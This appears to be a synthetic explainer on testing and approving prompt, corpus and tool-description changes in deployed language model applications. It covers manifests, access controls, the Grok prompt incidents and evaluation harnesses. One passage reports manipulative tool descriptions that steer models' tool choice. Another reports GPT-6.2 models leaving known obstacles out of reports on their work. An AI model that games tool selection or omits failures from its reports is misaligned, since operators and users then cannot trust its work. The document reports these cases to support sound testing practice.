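# Testing and approving changes to prompts and datasets in deployed language model applications

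## What changes in a deployed language model application, and what is a release gate?

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes a likely continuation. Companies usually build an application around the model that adds instructions and fetched documents to the customer's message, sends everything to the model and returns the reply. Support chats, document search and coding assistants work this way. After launch, the company keeps changing the instructions and documents, often without changing any program code.

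A release gate is a check that a change must pass before it reaches users. Software companies have long used such checks for code, but the practice is less settled for language model applications. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), a proposal for combining tests, monitoring and release checks, describes the existing checks as often ad hoc and attributes silent regressions to them. A regression is behaviour that was acceptable before a change and is worse after it.

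### The parts that determine an answer

Take an invented retailer whose support assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day about orders, refunds, deliveries and warranties. Its answers depend on eight things:

- the model version, which the retailer rents from a provider and names in each request;
- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the retailer, as operator, places before the customer's messages;
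- examples in the prompt, here a few sample exchanges in the right tone and format;
- the retrieval corpus, meaning the documents (the returns policy, say) that the application searches and passes to the model as material for its answer;
- fine-tuning data, meaning examples for training an existing model further for a purpose, here past chats that staff rated highly;
- tool descriptions, the short texts from which the model picks a function to call, such as "look up order" or "issue refund";
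- sampling settings, which govern how much chance enters the choice of each word;
- filters, separate programs that block or alter messages on the way in or out.

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding which tests to run first after a change. It gives a similar list and adds the ordinary code that connects the parts.

Changing a tool's description can change how often a model uses it, but a team could easily leave descriptions off the list because they look like documentation. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two tools with identical functions and edited the description of one. Adding a sentence that called the tool the most effective for its purpose and urged its use whenever possible made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it more than seven times as often as the other. The effect is probably weaker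 in practice, where tools differ in what they do, but it could still matter to a retailer with one tool for refunds and another for store credit. A false description can also do more damage than a missing tool. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), rewriting descriptions reduced the success of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, more than removing a tool or adding a fake one did. A wrong description is also harder to notice than a missing tool, because the tool still runs and raises no error.

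The retailer does not control every item. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced on 30 September that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, so every application using it had to be switched to another model within two months. The October notes for Claude Haiku 5.5 warn that requests which set the usual sampling parameters can now return an error. A company using either model has to test a change that it did not propose.

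### One line in the prompt

Suppose the retailer's support manager finds the replies too long and adds "Be concise" to the system prompt. The edit and its effects here are invented but plausible.

A customer asks whether she can return opened headphones. The old reply said no, for hygiene reasons, unless they are faulty. The new reply just says no, which is wrong because hers are faulty. Another customer writes that a birthday present came a day late, and the assistant gives the tracking status but no longer apologizes first. A third asks whether a cleaning spray is safe near a baby. The assistant used to decline to give medical advice and then point to the safety sheet and a helpline, but now it only declines. If one conversation in 200 depends on an omitted exception like the one for faulty headphones, 500 customers a day get a wrong answer.

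Evidence on real models suggests that the manager could not have predicted the result. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions under neutral system prompts and under prompts asking for brevity. On questions built around false information, asking for brevity significantly affected 11 of the 17, with drops of up to 20%, probably because correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may be less affected.

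Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found the opposite. Capping answer length raised large models' accuracy by about 26 percentage points on 115 benchmark problems where they had done worse than small models. Hakim chose those problems because the large models were failing them, so almost any new prompt might have helped somewhat. Even so, the gain did not extend to reading comprehension, where the large models fell slightly further behind. Whether brevity helps depends on the task and the model, so a company has to measure the effect on its own tasks and models.

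Other well-meant additions behave the same way. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added a set of generic rules to the prompts of two small models and ran 30 test cases per task. With the rules, Qwen 2.5's score rose from 4 to 22 on extracting data in a strict format, but fell from 26 to 9 on answering from supplied documents with citations. Llama 3's score on the second task rose from 19 to 22. Thirty cases are few and the models are weak by current standards, but a fall from 26 to 9 is far too large to be chance.

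Large models and careful teams face this difficulty too. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line limiting the length of replies to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding assistant, after weeks of internal testing had found no regression. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line four days after release.

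In *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people who build software on prompts and who called prompts "finicky" and "fragile". One had asked for explanations that a sixth grader could follow and got long ones, which became shorter after the participant added that sixth graders do not much like reading. Even participants who had written dozens of prompts could not reliably predict what an edit would do. When an output was wrong, they struggled to say which part of the prompt had caused it, whereas a programmer can often trace a fault to one line of code.

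### Why ordinary software tests fall short

A conventional test gives a program a fixed input and compares the output with the one correct result. If they differ, the program has a fault. Several assumptions behind this method do not hold for language model applications.

The output varies from run to run. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the application draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the application always picks the most probable token. On commercial services, the output can still vary at this setting. *The Great Pretender* (2026) sent each of its test prompts ten times at temperature 0 and found that the replies were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

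*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the cause to how computers add numbers. They round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. The batch size varies with how busy the server is, and it affects the order of the additions. The difference is usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and the text differs from there on. The company sent one request about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

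Engineers can remove this variation by keeping the order of the additions the same for every batch size. With the order fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix slows the model, however. In a separate trial on a smaller model, work that normally took 26 seconds took 42. A retailer that rents its model cannot control whether the fix is applied.

Test scores also vary between runs when nothing has been edited. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) examined 60,000 runs by agents, meaning models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools. The success rate from a single pass through the tests varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the pass. So a two-point drop after an edit may have nothing to do with the edit, and it takes statistics to work out how many test cases are needed to tell.

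A question can also have many acceptable answers. "You have 30 days to return it" and "Returns close 30 days after delivery" both serve the retailer's customer, but a test that compares exact text would fail one of them. "You have a month" is usually close enough, but it is wrong in February, which has fewer than 30 days. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and Commey points out that the standard often goes unwritten, since a terse answer suits one customer and gives another too little help.

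Finally, one failed case doesn't necessarily mean that the system got worse. Muse and colleagues observe that a new version can raise overall accuracy and still miss cases that the old one got right, so a rule that any failure blocks release would block nearly every change. They also find the overall score too coarse. Suppose the retailer has 1,000 test cases, 50 of them about refunds, and a change breaks 10 refund cases but fixes 12 others. The overall score rises by 0.2 percentage points, even though a fifth of the refund cases have gone from right to wrong. The remedy is to group related cases, such as all the refund questions, into slices, score each slice separately, and compare it with its own earlier result.

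### From proposal to rollback

At the invented retailer, the "be concise" edit would travel as follows.

1. Proposal: the support manager writes down the new line and the problem it should solve.
2. Versioning: the team saves the new prompt under its own number, with a manifest that records the exact version of every other component.
3. Review: a colleague compares the old and new text and asks which kinds of conversation the difference could affect.
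4. Offline tests: an evaluation harness, software that runs test cases against an application, grades the outputs and reports scores, tries both the candidate and the baseline, which is the version now in use.
5. Red-team review: a red team, people or programs working on the retailer's behalf, attacks the candidate in search of failures that the test cases do not cover.
6. Sign-off: a named person or body records the decision that the change may go out.
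7. Staged release: a small share of customers gets the change before the rest, which engineers call a canary release.
8. Monitoring: staff watch complaints, repeat contacts and samples of live conversations for signs of harm.
9. Rollback: if the signs are bad, the retailer returns to the earlier version.

Teams can place gates at several points along this path, most often after the offline tests and before each expansion of the release. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a gate used for an internal marketing assistant. Whenever a developer merged a change into the main copy of the code, the system ran the new build through a bank of test scenarios and returned one of three verdicts: promote, hold for a person to examine, or reject. Held and rejected builds supplied new test scenarios. The gate rejected two builds in 38 runs.

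The path works only for changes that somebody recognises as changes. When the retailer's legal department uploads a revised returns policy, the assistant's answers may shift more than they would after any prompt edit, but nobody in the department thinks of the upload as a software release.

### Worse than before, or not good enough

A gate can test whether the candidate is worse than the baseline and whether it is good enough to serve customers at all. A candidate can pass one test and fail the other, so a gate that uses only one will let some bad changes through.

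Maiorano's gate used fixed standards. A build had to complete at least 80% of its test tasks, although early runs had managed 92 to 95%. Maiorano left this wide margin so that the growing test bank would not trigger false alarms. But a build that fell from 93% to 81% would have met the standard while failing almost three times as many tasks. Only a comparison with the baseline would show this drop, which would mean 12,000 more failed conversations a day at the invented retailer if the tests mirrored real traffic.

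Sometimes a company sees a decline in quality and accepts it. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because its tests showed "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency for the majority of tasks". The company judged the extra speed worth the loss in quality. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change about a month later. Its tests had measured the loss correctly, but the company had misjudged how much decline users would tolerate.

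Conversely, a candidate can beat the baseline and still be unfit for use. With the generic rules in Commey's experiment, Llama 3 went from 0 to 2 correct cases out of 30 on strict data extraction. A test that only compares the candidate with the baseline would approve that change.

Suppose a retailer's live assistant answers 82% of warranty questions correctly, a candidate answers 88%, and company policy requires 90%. Blocking the candidate would keep customers on the worse version. The retailer should probably release it as an improvement, record the exception, and send warranty questions to human staff until the figure reaches 90%. A gate that can only pass or fail a candidate doesn't allow this, so the company needs to decide beforehand who may grant such an exception.

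Comparing each release with the last also has a weakness, because small declines can add up unnoticed. If the tests cannot detect a half-point drop, quality can fall six points over twelve releases without a failed check. A fixed minimum prevents further decline, but only once quality has fallen to that level.

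## How are prompts versioned, and who may change them?

A company can compare a candidate with the baseline only if it knows exactly what each one contains. Prompts make this harder because the file a developer edits is rarely the whole text that reaches the model. Most prompts in applications are templates, meaning fixed wording with named gaps that the program fills in at run time. The invented retailer's template might include "Today is {date}", "The customer's membership level is {tier}" and, near the end, "{seasonal_notice}".

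Teams often keep the template in a repository, a store of files that preserves every earlier version and records who changed what. They also need a manifest to find out which model was running when a customer got a bad answer three weeks ago, or which returns policy the application was searching that day, because the repository only holds the history of the template's wording.

### What a manifest holds

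Here is a short, invented one for the retailer's assistant. It continues the example of the "be concise" edit. The first candidate, version 42, left exceptions out of its answers, and the support manager wrote a replacement.

```
release:      support assistant, version 43
template:     support.txt, fingerprint 9f2c41
values:       date, tier, order_status, seasonal_notice
model:        provider's version of 2026-09-14, fine-tuned on data set 5
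settings:     temperature 0.3, replies up to 600 tokens
tool texts:   version 12
corpus:       snapshot of 2026-11-30
filters:      version 7
author:       support manager
reason:       replies too long; version 42 lost exceptions to rules
tests:        run 318: 912 of 1,000 passed (version 41: 909)
approved by:  head of customer service, 2026-12-02
```

The fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the template's text. Changing a single comma produces a different code, so two people can check that they have the same template by comparing codes. The model entry gives a dated version because providers often offer a general name that points to the newest version. A company that records only the general name can't later tell which model it tested.

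The "Reason" entry matters more for prompts than for code. Liang and colleagues point out that developers of ordinary software state their requirements outside the code, whereas a prompt is both the requirement and the implementation. Suppose the retailer's prompt contains the line "Do not mention delivery dates." It may be company policy, a patch for an old model that made up dates, or a leftover from an experiment. If nobody recorded the reason, the next editor can't judge whether the line can be removed and will probably leave it in.

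### The prompt as the model receives it

The same release, described by the same manifest, can send the model very different text from one conversation to the next. If the marketing team types "Clearance items are final sale" into the seasonal notice, every customer's assistant gets a new instruction and may well apply it to faulty goods, even though the returns policy exempts them. If the order database is slow one evening and the order status arrives blank, the assistant might guess where the parcel is. In both cases the template and its fingerprint are unchanged, so an engineer who looks up the template afterwards will find nothing wrong with it.

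The application therefore has to log the assembled prompt, the complete text sent to the model, together with the number of the release that produced it. The best place to capture the prompt is the last step before the request is sent, because code that runs after the capture could still add text. The logs need little storage. If an assembled prompt runs to 3,000 words, or about 20 kilobytes, logging one request from each of the retailer's 100,000 daily conversations takes 2 gigabytes a day.

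Privacy is a bigger problem, because the assembled prompt contains names, orders and complaints. The retailer could mask those details, let only a few people read the logs and delete them after some weeks. It could also store the filled-in values separately from the template and rebuild the prompt on request. That takes less space, but the result is reliable only if the rebuilding code matches the code that originally ran, so at least a sample of complete prompts is worth keeping.

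Outside researchers have also had difficulty reconstructing prompts. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) studied how developers change prompts in public software projects and tried to rerun some of the prompts before and after an edit. Many depended on user input, databases or outside services, and the full text was hard to reconstruct without examples of those values. Developers had also often split a prompt into pieces across the code and joined them only when calling the model, so searching the files turned up fragments.

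### How developers change prompts

Tafreshipour and colleagues started with a collection of prompts from about 20,000 Python projects on GitHub. They kept projects with at least 50 stars (users' bookmarks), 10 contributors and six months of activity, and traced each prompt's history up to August 2024. They found 1,262 changed prompts in 243 projects. Many edits did several things at once, so they counted 1,463 separate changes.

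Prompts mostly grew, as developers added something, such as an instruction or an example, in 30% of the changes and removed something in only 9%. They altered the meaning of existing text in 26% and rephrased it without altering the meaning in 17%. Most of the remaining changes were to formatting, spelling or order. Of the additions, removals and changes of meaning, 60% concerned rules and constraints on how the model should do its job, and only two of 942 affected the statement of the job.

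The interviews by Liang and colleagues, also from 2024, suggest where the rules come from. Developers ran a prompt, saw the model do something they disliked, formed a theory about why, and added a rule, which they called a "guideline", a "rule" or a "mandate". The researchers describe the work as "rapid and unsystematic". Some participants put examples in their prompts to get better results, while others left them out because they thought the model would copy them too closely. A prompt edited by several people could easily contain rules based on incompatible theories.

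Developers rarely explained prompt changes in their commit messages, the notes they attach when they save a change. Of 931 messages, 204 mentioned the prompt at all, and 142 of those were as general as "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts". Only 62, about one in 15 of the total, gave any detail on what had changed or why. The true share may be somewhat different, because Tafreshipour and colleagues used a language model to find the relevant messages, but the error would have to be very large for the changes to count as well documented.

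The researchers also looked for edits that made a prompt contradict itself. A language model flagged 205 candidates, and two of the researchers confirmed 15. In one, a developer changed an instruction to write code "in chunks of 400 lines" to 150 lines, but left an instruction to write the next 400 at the end of the prompt. In another, a developer added "Keep it short!" to a prompt for chapters of "a meaningful length and not short". The 15 cases are about 1% of the 1,262 edits, but this is a minimum because nobody read the edits the model hadn't flagged.

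A reviewer has to read the entire prompt, because review tools normally show only the changed lines and a little of the text around them. The change from 400 to 150 looks fine in that view because the line it contradicts wasn't edited. A model can help, although the one in the study raised about 14 flags for each real contradiction. Current models would probably do better.

The edits' effect on the output is mostly unknown. Of 101 projects with documented prompt changes, only seven had tests or sample inputs that the researchers could run. In four, the output changed as the developer had intended. In two it did not change, even though one of the edits had added examples, and in one it changed in an unintended way. Seven projects are far too few to estimate a rate, and the lack of a usable prompt test in the other 94 matters more.

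These findings describe past practice in open-source projects. The period they cover ended in August 2024, when many teams were building their first applications on language models. Companies with paying customers may have kept better records even then.

### Three changes to Grok

The best-known failures of prompt control happened in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot, Grok, has its own app and replies to posts on the social network X.

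In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. The company removed it after users complained. Babuschkin blamed the employee's unfamiliarity with xAI's culture, which seems beside the point, since a long-serving employee could also have changed Grok's instructions for all its users. The system did not require a second person to approve the change.

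By May, xAI had a review process for prompt changes. Early on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X, and the bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, that it violated company policy, and that whoever made it had "circumvented" the review. The company needed to take away people's ability to write to the live system directly. A stricter review would not have helped, since people could change the running prompt without going through it.

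The July failure began late on July 7, when xAI updated code upstream of the Grok bot and the update restored instructions that the company had retired. These included instructions not to worry about offending people who are politically correct and to match the tone of the post being answered. Grok then praised Hitler and echoed extremist users. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI identified the responsible lines by ablation, which here meant removing instructions and measuring what changed.

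Even a perfectly executed prompt review could have missed this problem, because the retired lines were visible only in the assembled prompt. Nobody had proposed new wording, so a reviewer of the current prompt file would have had no change to read, and a code reviewer might have seen a routine update.

xAI had announced several remedies in May. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could examine every change, add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. None of these prevented the July failure, and the 16 hours suggest that the monitoring was either slow to notice or slow to act.

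Publishing prompts makes a quiet political edit like the one in February riskier and gives outsiders a dated record. But the published files are templates, so a reader sees the gaps but not what the running system puts into them, and has only the company's word that the system is using the published file. In July, readers of the repository noticed a recently added line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and xAI deleted it on July 8 as the scandal grew. Four days later, xAI blamed the retired instructions. Both may have contributed, but an outsider with only the published prompt could not have found the retired instructions.

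### Controls on who can change what

The Grok failures require different controls, so a company that adopts only one could still have the other failures. Most of these controls come from ordinary software practice and need little adaptation.

Teams usually start by protecting a branch. A branch is one series of versions in a repository, and the live application normally runs from a particular one. The hosting service accepts a change to a protected branch only if certain conditions hold, such as a passed test run and another person's approval. The support manager at the invented retailer can still write a new line of the prompt whenever she likes, but she can't make it live on her own.

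The second approver should be someone who could plausibly object. An engineer can spot a broken placeholder but may not know that the returns policy exempts faulty goods, so someone from customer service or legal needs to read a change to refund wording. Even a good reader catches only some problems. The length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code would have looked harmless to almost anyone, and finding that sort of fault takes tests. Reading works better for edits like the February one, where the problem is clear from the wording.

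Neither control works if people can bypass the repository. With restricted production access, only an automated release program can write to the live system, and it installs only versions from the protected branch. A few administrators will always be able to override this, so the system should record each override in a log that they cannot edit.

The same restriction has to cover text that enters through variables. If the marketing team can type anything into the seasonal notice, it can edit the prompt, regardless of who has access to the template. The retailer could offer a menu of approved notices instead, or send each new notice through the same approval as a prompt change. Dates and order numbers only need to be present and correctly formatted.

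Comparing the running prompt with the approved one addresses the July incident most directly. A program takes a sample of assembled prompts from the log, removes the values inserted into the template, and computes the fingerprint of what remains. If it differs from the fingerprint in the manifest, the program alerts whoever is on duty. This check would immediately reveal extra instructions added by old code, provided that the sample comes from the final step before the model. It would also have exposed the May edit, however it was made. The program should run under a different team's account, because otherwise an administrator who can change the prompt could also turn off the alert.

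The program can confirm that a retrieved document is in the right place, but it can't check the document's content, which is new each time and has no approved fingerprint. A bad instruction inside a document would therefore pass.

Finally, there has to be a fast way to make urgent changes. Suppose the invented retailer learns at 2 a.m. that a space heater it sells can catch fire, while its assistant is still telling customers the heater is safe to leave on overnight. The engineer on duty should be able to add a warning without waiting for the head of customer service to wake up. The system should notify others immediately and remove the change after, say, 24 hours unless a second person approves it. Where possible, the engineer should instead restore an earlier approved version or switch off the affected topic, since neither requires writing a new instruction in a hurry.

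The later review has to happen, or the emergency route will become the normal one. Counting emergency changes helps detect this. If 12 of the retailer's 30 prompt changes in a quarter are emergencies, either its ordinary approval is too slow or people are avoiding it.

### Why a prompt belongs to one model

The manifest lists the prompt and the model version together because a test result holds only for the pair. Liang and colleagues describe prompts as "overfit", meaning fitted so closely to one set of cases that they work poorly on others. Developers work out the wording by watching one model and correcting what it does. One participant found that one model followed certain instructions closely while another followed them less strictly. A rule repeated in capitals for the less strict model might make the other apply it where it doesn't belong.

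In some of the commit messages that Tafreshipour and colleagues read, developers state that they changed a prompt to suit a particular model. One wrote "adjust prompt for gpt-4-turbo", and another explained that the new wording made GPT-3.5 produce questions in the right format more reliably. Both models are long obsolete. If either change is still in use, it may be correcting a problem that the current model doesn't have.

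OpenAI provided a recent example in November 2026, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), relays OpenAI's finding that both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For instance, a model might find that a file it needed was missing, carry on without it, and not tell the user. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

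Adding these instructions was a sensible repair and much quicker than retraining the model. But they are in Codex rather than the model, so a company that calls GPT-6.2 from its own application does not automatically get them and would have to write and test its own. At the invented retailer, the equivalent failure would be an assistant that could not open a customer's order and gave a general answer about delivery times without mentioning that the lookup had failed.

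The repair may also stop being useful when the model changes. A later model might report obstacles without any reminder, making the line unnecessary. Or it might overapply the line and list every trivial problem, so that users stop reading the reports. The team can't tell from the wording which will happen, so it has to run its tests on each new model with and without the line.

To do this for every line, the retailer would need 40,000 runs (40 rules times 1,000 test cases), and more to allow for chance variation. Removing rules one at a time would also miss those that matter only in combination. The team would need fewer runs if the writer of each corrective line marked it, when adding it, with the model it was meant for and the test cases that prompted it. At the next model change, the team could start with those lines and cases, plus a full run of the whole prompt. This requires recording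 the reason for each line at the time, but about 14 in 15 of the commits in the 2024 study had no recorded reason.

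## How does an evaluation harness turn test results into a release decision?

The invented retailer's manifest for version 43 has one line about testing, which records that the version passed 912 of 1,000 cases and the baseline, version 41, passed 909. An evaluation harness produced these totals by running the same cases on both versions, grading every reply and adding up the grades. The retailer then needed a rule for deciding from the totals whether to release version 43. A mistake at any of these steps can change the decision without making the final figure look less precise.

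### Where the test cases come from

A test case is an input together with a standard for success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, describes one in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. The assistant has to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100, send a confirmation, show some empathy, and resolve the ticket within ten turns. Two experts who grade a reply separately should reach the same verdict. If they don't, the standard is too vague and the case adds noise to every score.

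Real conversations are an obvious source of cases because they contain customers' own wording. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how Dropbox collected and anonymised common queries from employees using Dash, its search assistant. Past failures are another source. Turning each confirmed complaint into a case lets the retailer notice if the same fault returns. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple cases of this sort, since early changes to an application tend to have effects large enough for a small set to detect.

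Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, so an expert can write the test case in advance, such as a product safety expert writing one about a cleaning spray and a baby. Teams can also generate cases, as Dropbox did by having a language model write questions and answers from its most widely shared documents. Generated cases are easy to produce but often repetitive, so a thousand of them may contain far fewer than a thousand different tests. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, only about 7% of 4,000 support tickets made from templates had a unique summary, compared with 40% of 500 tickets that a language model had helped to write.

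The set also needs cases in which the right answer is no. If every refund case involves a customer who is entitled to a refund, an assistant that refunds everybody passes them all. Anthropic had this problem with web search in its Claude app and wrote some questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and others that did not, such as who founded Apple.

Teams usually keep one set of cases frozen and let another grow. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact frozen set of core tasks and earlier failures. The harness runs it whenever the model, the prompt templates or the retrieval ranking changes, and after major updates to the documents. Because the cases stay the same, a lower score can't be due to harder questions. But a frozen set gradually goes out of date because it has no questions about newly launched products. After enough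 edits, the prompt may also fit those cases better than it fits real customers' questions.

The growing set covers new products and new failures, but its scores are hard to compare over time. The test bank for the marketing assistant that Maiorano studied grew from 59 scenarios to 133 in four weeks, and the success rate drifted down from 100% to as low as 91.5%. Maiorano attributes the drop to harder tests, which is plausible, but the assistant could also have got slightly worse. Running the old version on the new cases would have shown whether it had. The retailer should therefore retest the baseline whenever it adds cases, instead of reusing the old score.

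### Running and grading the cases

The runner is the part of the harness that sends each test case to the application. It has to give both versions the same conditions. If one test involves cancelling an order and another involves checking where that order is, the result depends on which ran first. Anthropic found that Claude did better on some internal tests because it could read the history of changes left by earlier attempts. The usual remedy is to reset everything before each attempt.

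Live data causes a similar problem, because stock levels and order histories change between the test of the baseline and the test of the candidate. *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)* (Xu, Flores and Jain, 2026) describes how the delivery company's test harness for its ordering assistant returns recorded responses instead of querying live systems, so that "Reorder my usuals" always refers to the same past orders. A second language model plays the customer and answers the assistant's questions. A full test runs 50 scenarios eight times each. Holding these 400 conversations by hand would take more than six hours, while the simulator takes about 20 minutes.

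Repeated attempts matter because one success is weak evidence of reliability. If an assistant handles a request correctly 75% of the time, it will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). A team can score the case by its average or require every attempt to pass. The average is fine for tone, but a single refund above the permitted amount should fail the case.

Next, graders score the replies. Some graders are ordinary code, which is fast, cheap and consistent. Code can check whether the refund exists in the payments database, which is better evidence than the reply "I've refunded you". But code is poor at judging open-ended text. Dropbox tried ROUGE, an older method that counts the words a reply shares with a reference answer, and found that it gave high scores to answers that left out their sources. For open-ended text, teams use a model judge, a language model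 that grades another model's outputs, and have people check a sample of its grades because the judge may be unreliable.

Graders have faults too, sometimes large ones. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public set of research tasks. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other problems, that the grader was rejecting "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the team fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%. Xu and colleagues also report that a meaningful share of the failures their harness flags are faults in the harness.

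A faulty grader does less harm when the harness compares two versions than when it checks a version against a fixed minimum score. If the grader wrongly rejects both versions' replies to the same 30 test cases, the difference between their scores is still right, but both may fall below the minimum. The comparison can still be wrong if the candidate changes its style. If the new version writes "24 months" where the old one wrote "two years", a strict grader could reject dozens of its correct answers, so somebody has to read the failures before rejecting a candidate.

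### Why an average needs hard gates

Grading leaves the team with thousands of separate results. *LLM Readiness Harness* combines six measures into one readiness score:

R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₆m₆

Each m is a measure between 0 and 1, where higher is better, and each w is its weight. The weights add up to 1. There are three sets of weights, one each for companies that care most about cost, risk or speed. The table below uses the risk-first weights. The scores for the baseline and the two candidates are invented.

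| Measure | Weight | Baseline | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Policy compliance | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Answer supported by documents | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Right documents retrieved | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Cost | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Response time | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| **Readiness score R** | | **0.900** | **0.825** | **0.900** |

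Candidate A breaks company policy in 40% of cases instead of 10%. If the tests mirrored real traffic, that would mean 30,000 more violations a day at the retailer. Yet R falls only from 0.900 to 0.825, because policy has a quarter of the weight. Candidate B breaks policy just as often but still matches the baseline's R of 0.900, because it improved on everything else. Giving policy more weight would make such increases harder to offset, but gains elsewhere could still make up for some additional violations.

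A missing result can raise a candidate's score, because the harness leaves out the absent measure and divides by the remaining weights. If the policy checks crash while testing candidate A, for example, its score rises from 0.825 to 0.900. The harness lists missing measures next to the score, but an automatic rule that uses only R would let the candidate through. A missing result on an essential measure should count as a failure.

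A hard gate, a condition that blocks release whatever the other scores are, fixes both problems. *LLM Readiness Harness* uses one for policy compliance, with rules such as never asking a user for a password. Dropbox blocks a change if a citation is missing or if the change breaks a numerical limit, such as at least 95% of replies arriving within five seconds. Scores for tone and formatting only go to a dashboard, where staff watch them over time.

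A hard gate needs a precise definition. *LLM Readiness Harness* reports that even the baseline prompts led to policy violations in 2 of 60 cases on one set of tickets and 4 of 60 on the other. A rule allowing no violations would have blocked the version already in use. The retailer could block a release over a single grave failure, such as revealing another customer's address, and set a maximum rate for lesser ones, such as failing to mention the helpline.

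### Testing a gate with prompts that should fail

A team can test its gate by planting a fault in a prompt and checking that the gate blocks it. *LLM Readiness Harness* reports four such trials, in which GPT-4.1 sorted support tickets into the right queue. One altered prompt lacked key safety constraints. Another shifted how the model chose between queues. The harness ran each on 60 customer-support tickets and 60 IT tickets, and the gate blocked all four. The paper gives rates, which correspond to these counts:

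| Tickets | Prompt | Followed policy | Correct queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Baseline | 58 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| Customer support | No safety constraints | 0 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Customer support | Shifted routing | 53 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| IT | Baseline | 56 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| IT | No safety constraints | 0 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| IT | Shifted routing | 54 of 59 | 22 of 59 |

Removing the safety constraints cut policy compliance by 0.97 and 0.93, drops that almost any compliance threshold would have caught. But the prompt without the constraints also sent slightly more tickets to the correct queue, so a gate based only on the main task would have approved it.

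The block in the last row looks more like noise. Policy compliance fell by 0.02 (five violations instead of four) and routing accuracy by 0.01 (22 correct queues instead of 23). One ticket is missing from that run, which by itself could account for the change in routing. In the same paper, three runs of one unchanged prompt on 200 IT tickets each had compliance scores from 0.940 to 0.965 and routing accuracy from 0.36 to 0.41. Different tickets probably explain part of that spread, but both ranges are wider than the falls that led to the block.

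The trials also included no harmless edit, so a gate that rejected everything would have had the same perfect record. To measure the gate's false alarm rate, the team would have to run the baseline against itself repeatedly and count the rejections. Readers can't work out this rate themselves because the paper does not state the thresholds.

An ordinary edit in the same paper increased policy violations more than the subtle planted fault did. The second version of the routing prompt dropped the queue definitions and added guidance on when to escalate, policy reminders and a stricter output format. Over three runs of 200 tickets, violations rose from 16 to 66 on customer-support tickets and from 26 to 75 on IT tickets. With 600 results for each version, chance can't plausibly explain these increases. The paper discusses the edit's speed and routing accuracy but reports no gate verdict on it.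 A policy gate strict enough to block one extra violation in 60 should have blocked this edit as well.

None of these comparisons would have shown that the whole approach was weak. GPT-4.1 sent about 30% of customer-support tickets and 40% of IT tickets to the correct queue, while a simple word-counting program trained on labelled tickets routed 50% and 88% correctly.

### Thirty-eight runs of one release gate

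The gate in the marketing assistant study by Maiorano, who also wrote *LLM Readiness Harness*, checks five measures separately instead of combining them into one score. It promotes a build only if all five meet their targets, rejects it if any measure falls below 70% of its target, and sends any other build to a person.

| Measure | Target | Rejection below | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
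| Task success | 80% | 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Keeps track of earlier turns | 90% | 63% | 100% |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | 66.5% | 96–100% |
| Sources cited where needed | 80% | 56% | 50–100% |
| Time within which 95% of replies arrive | under 15 seconds | unclear | 8.0–14.6 seconds |

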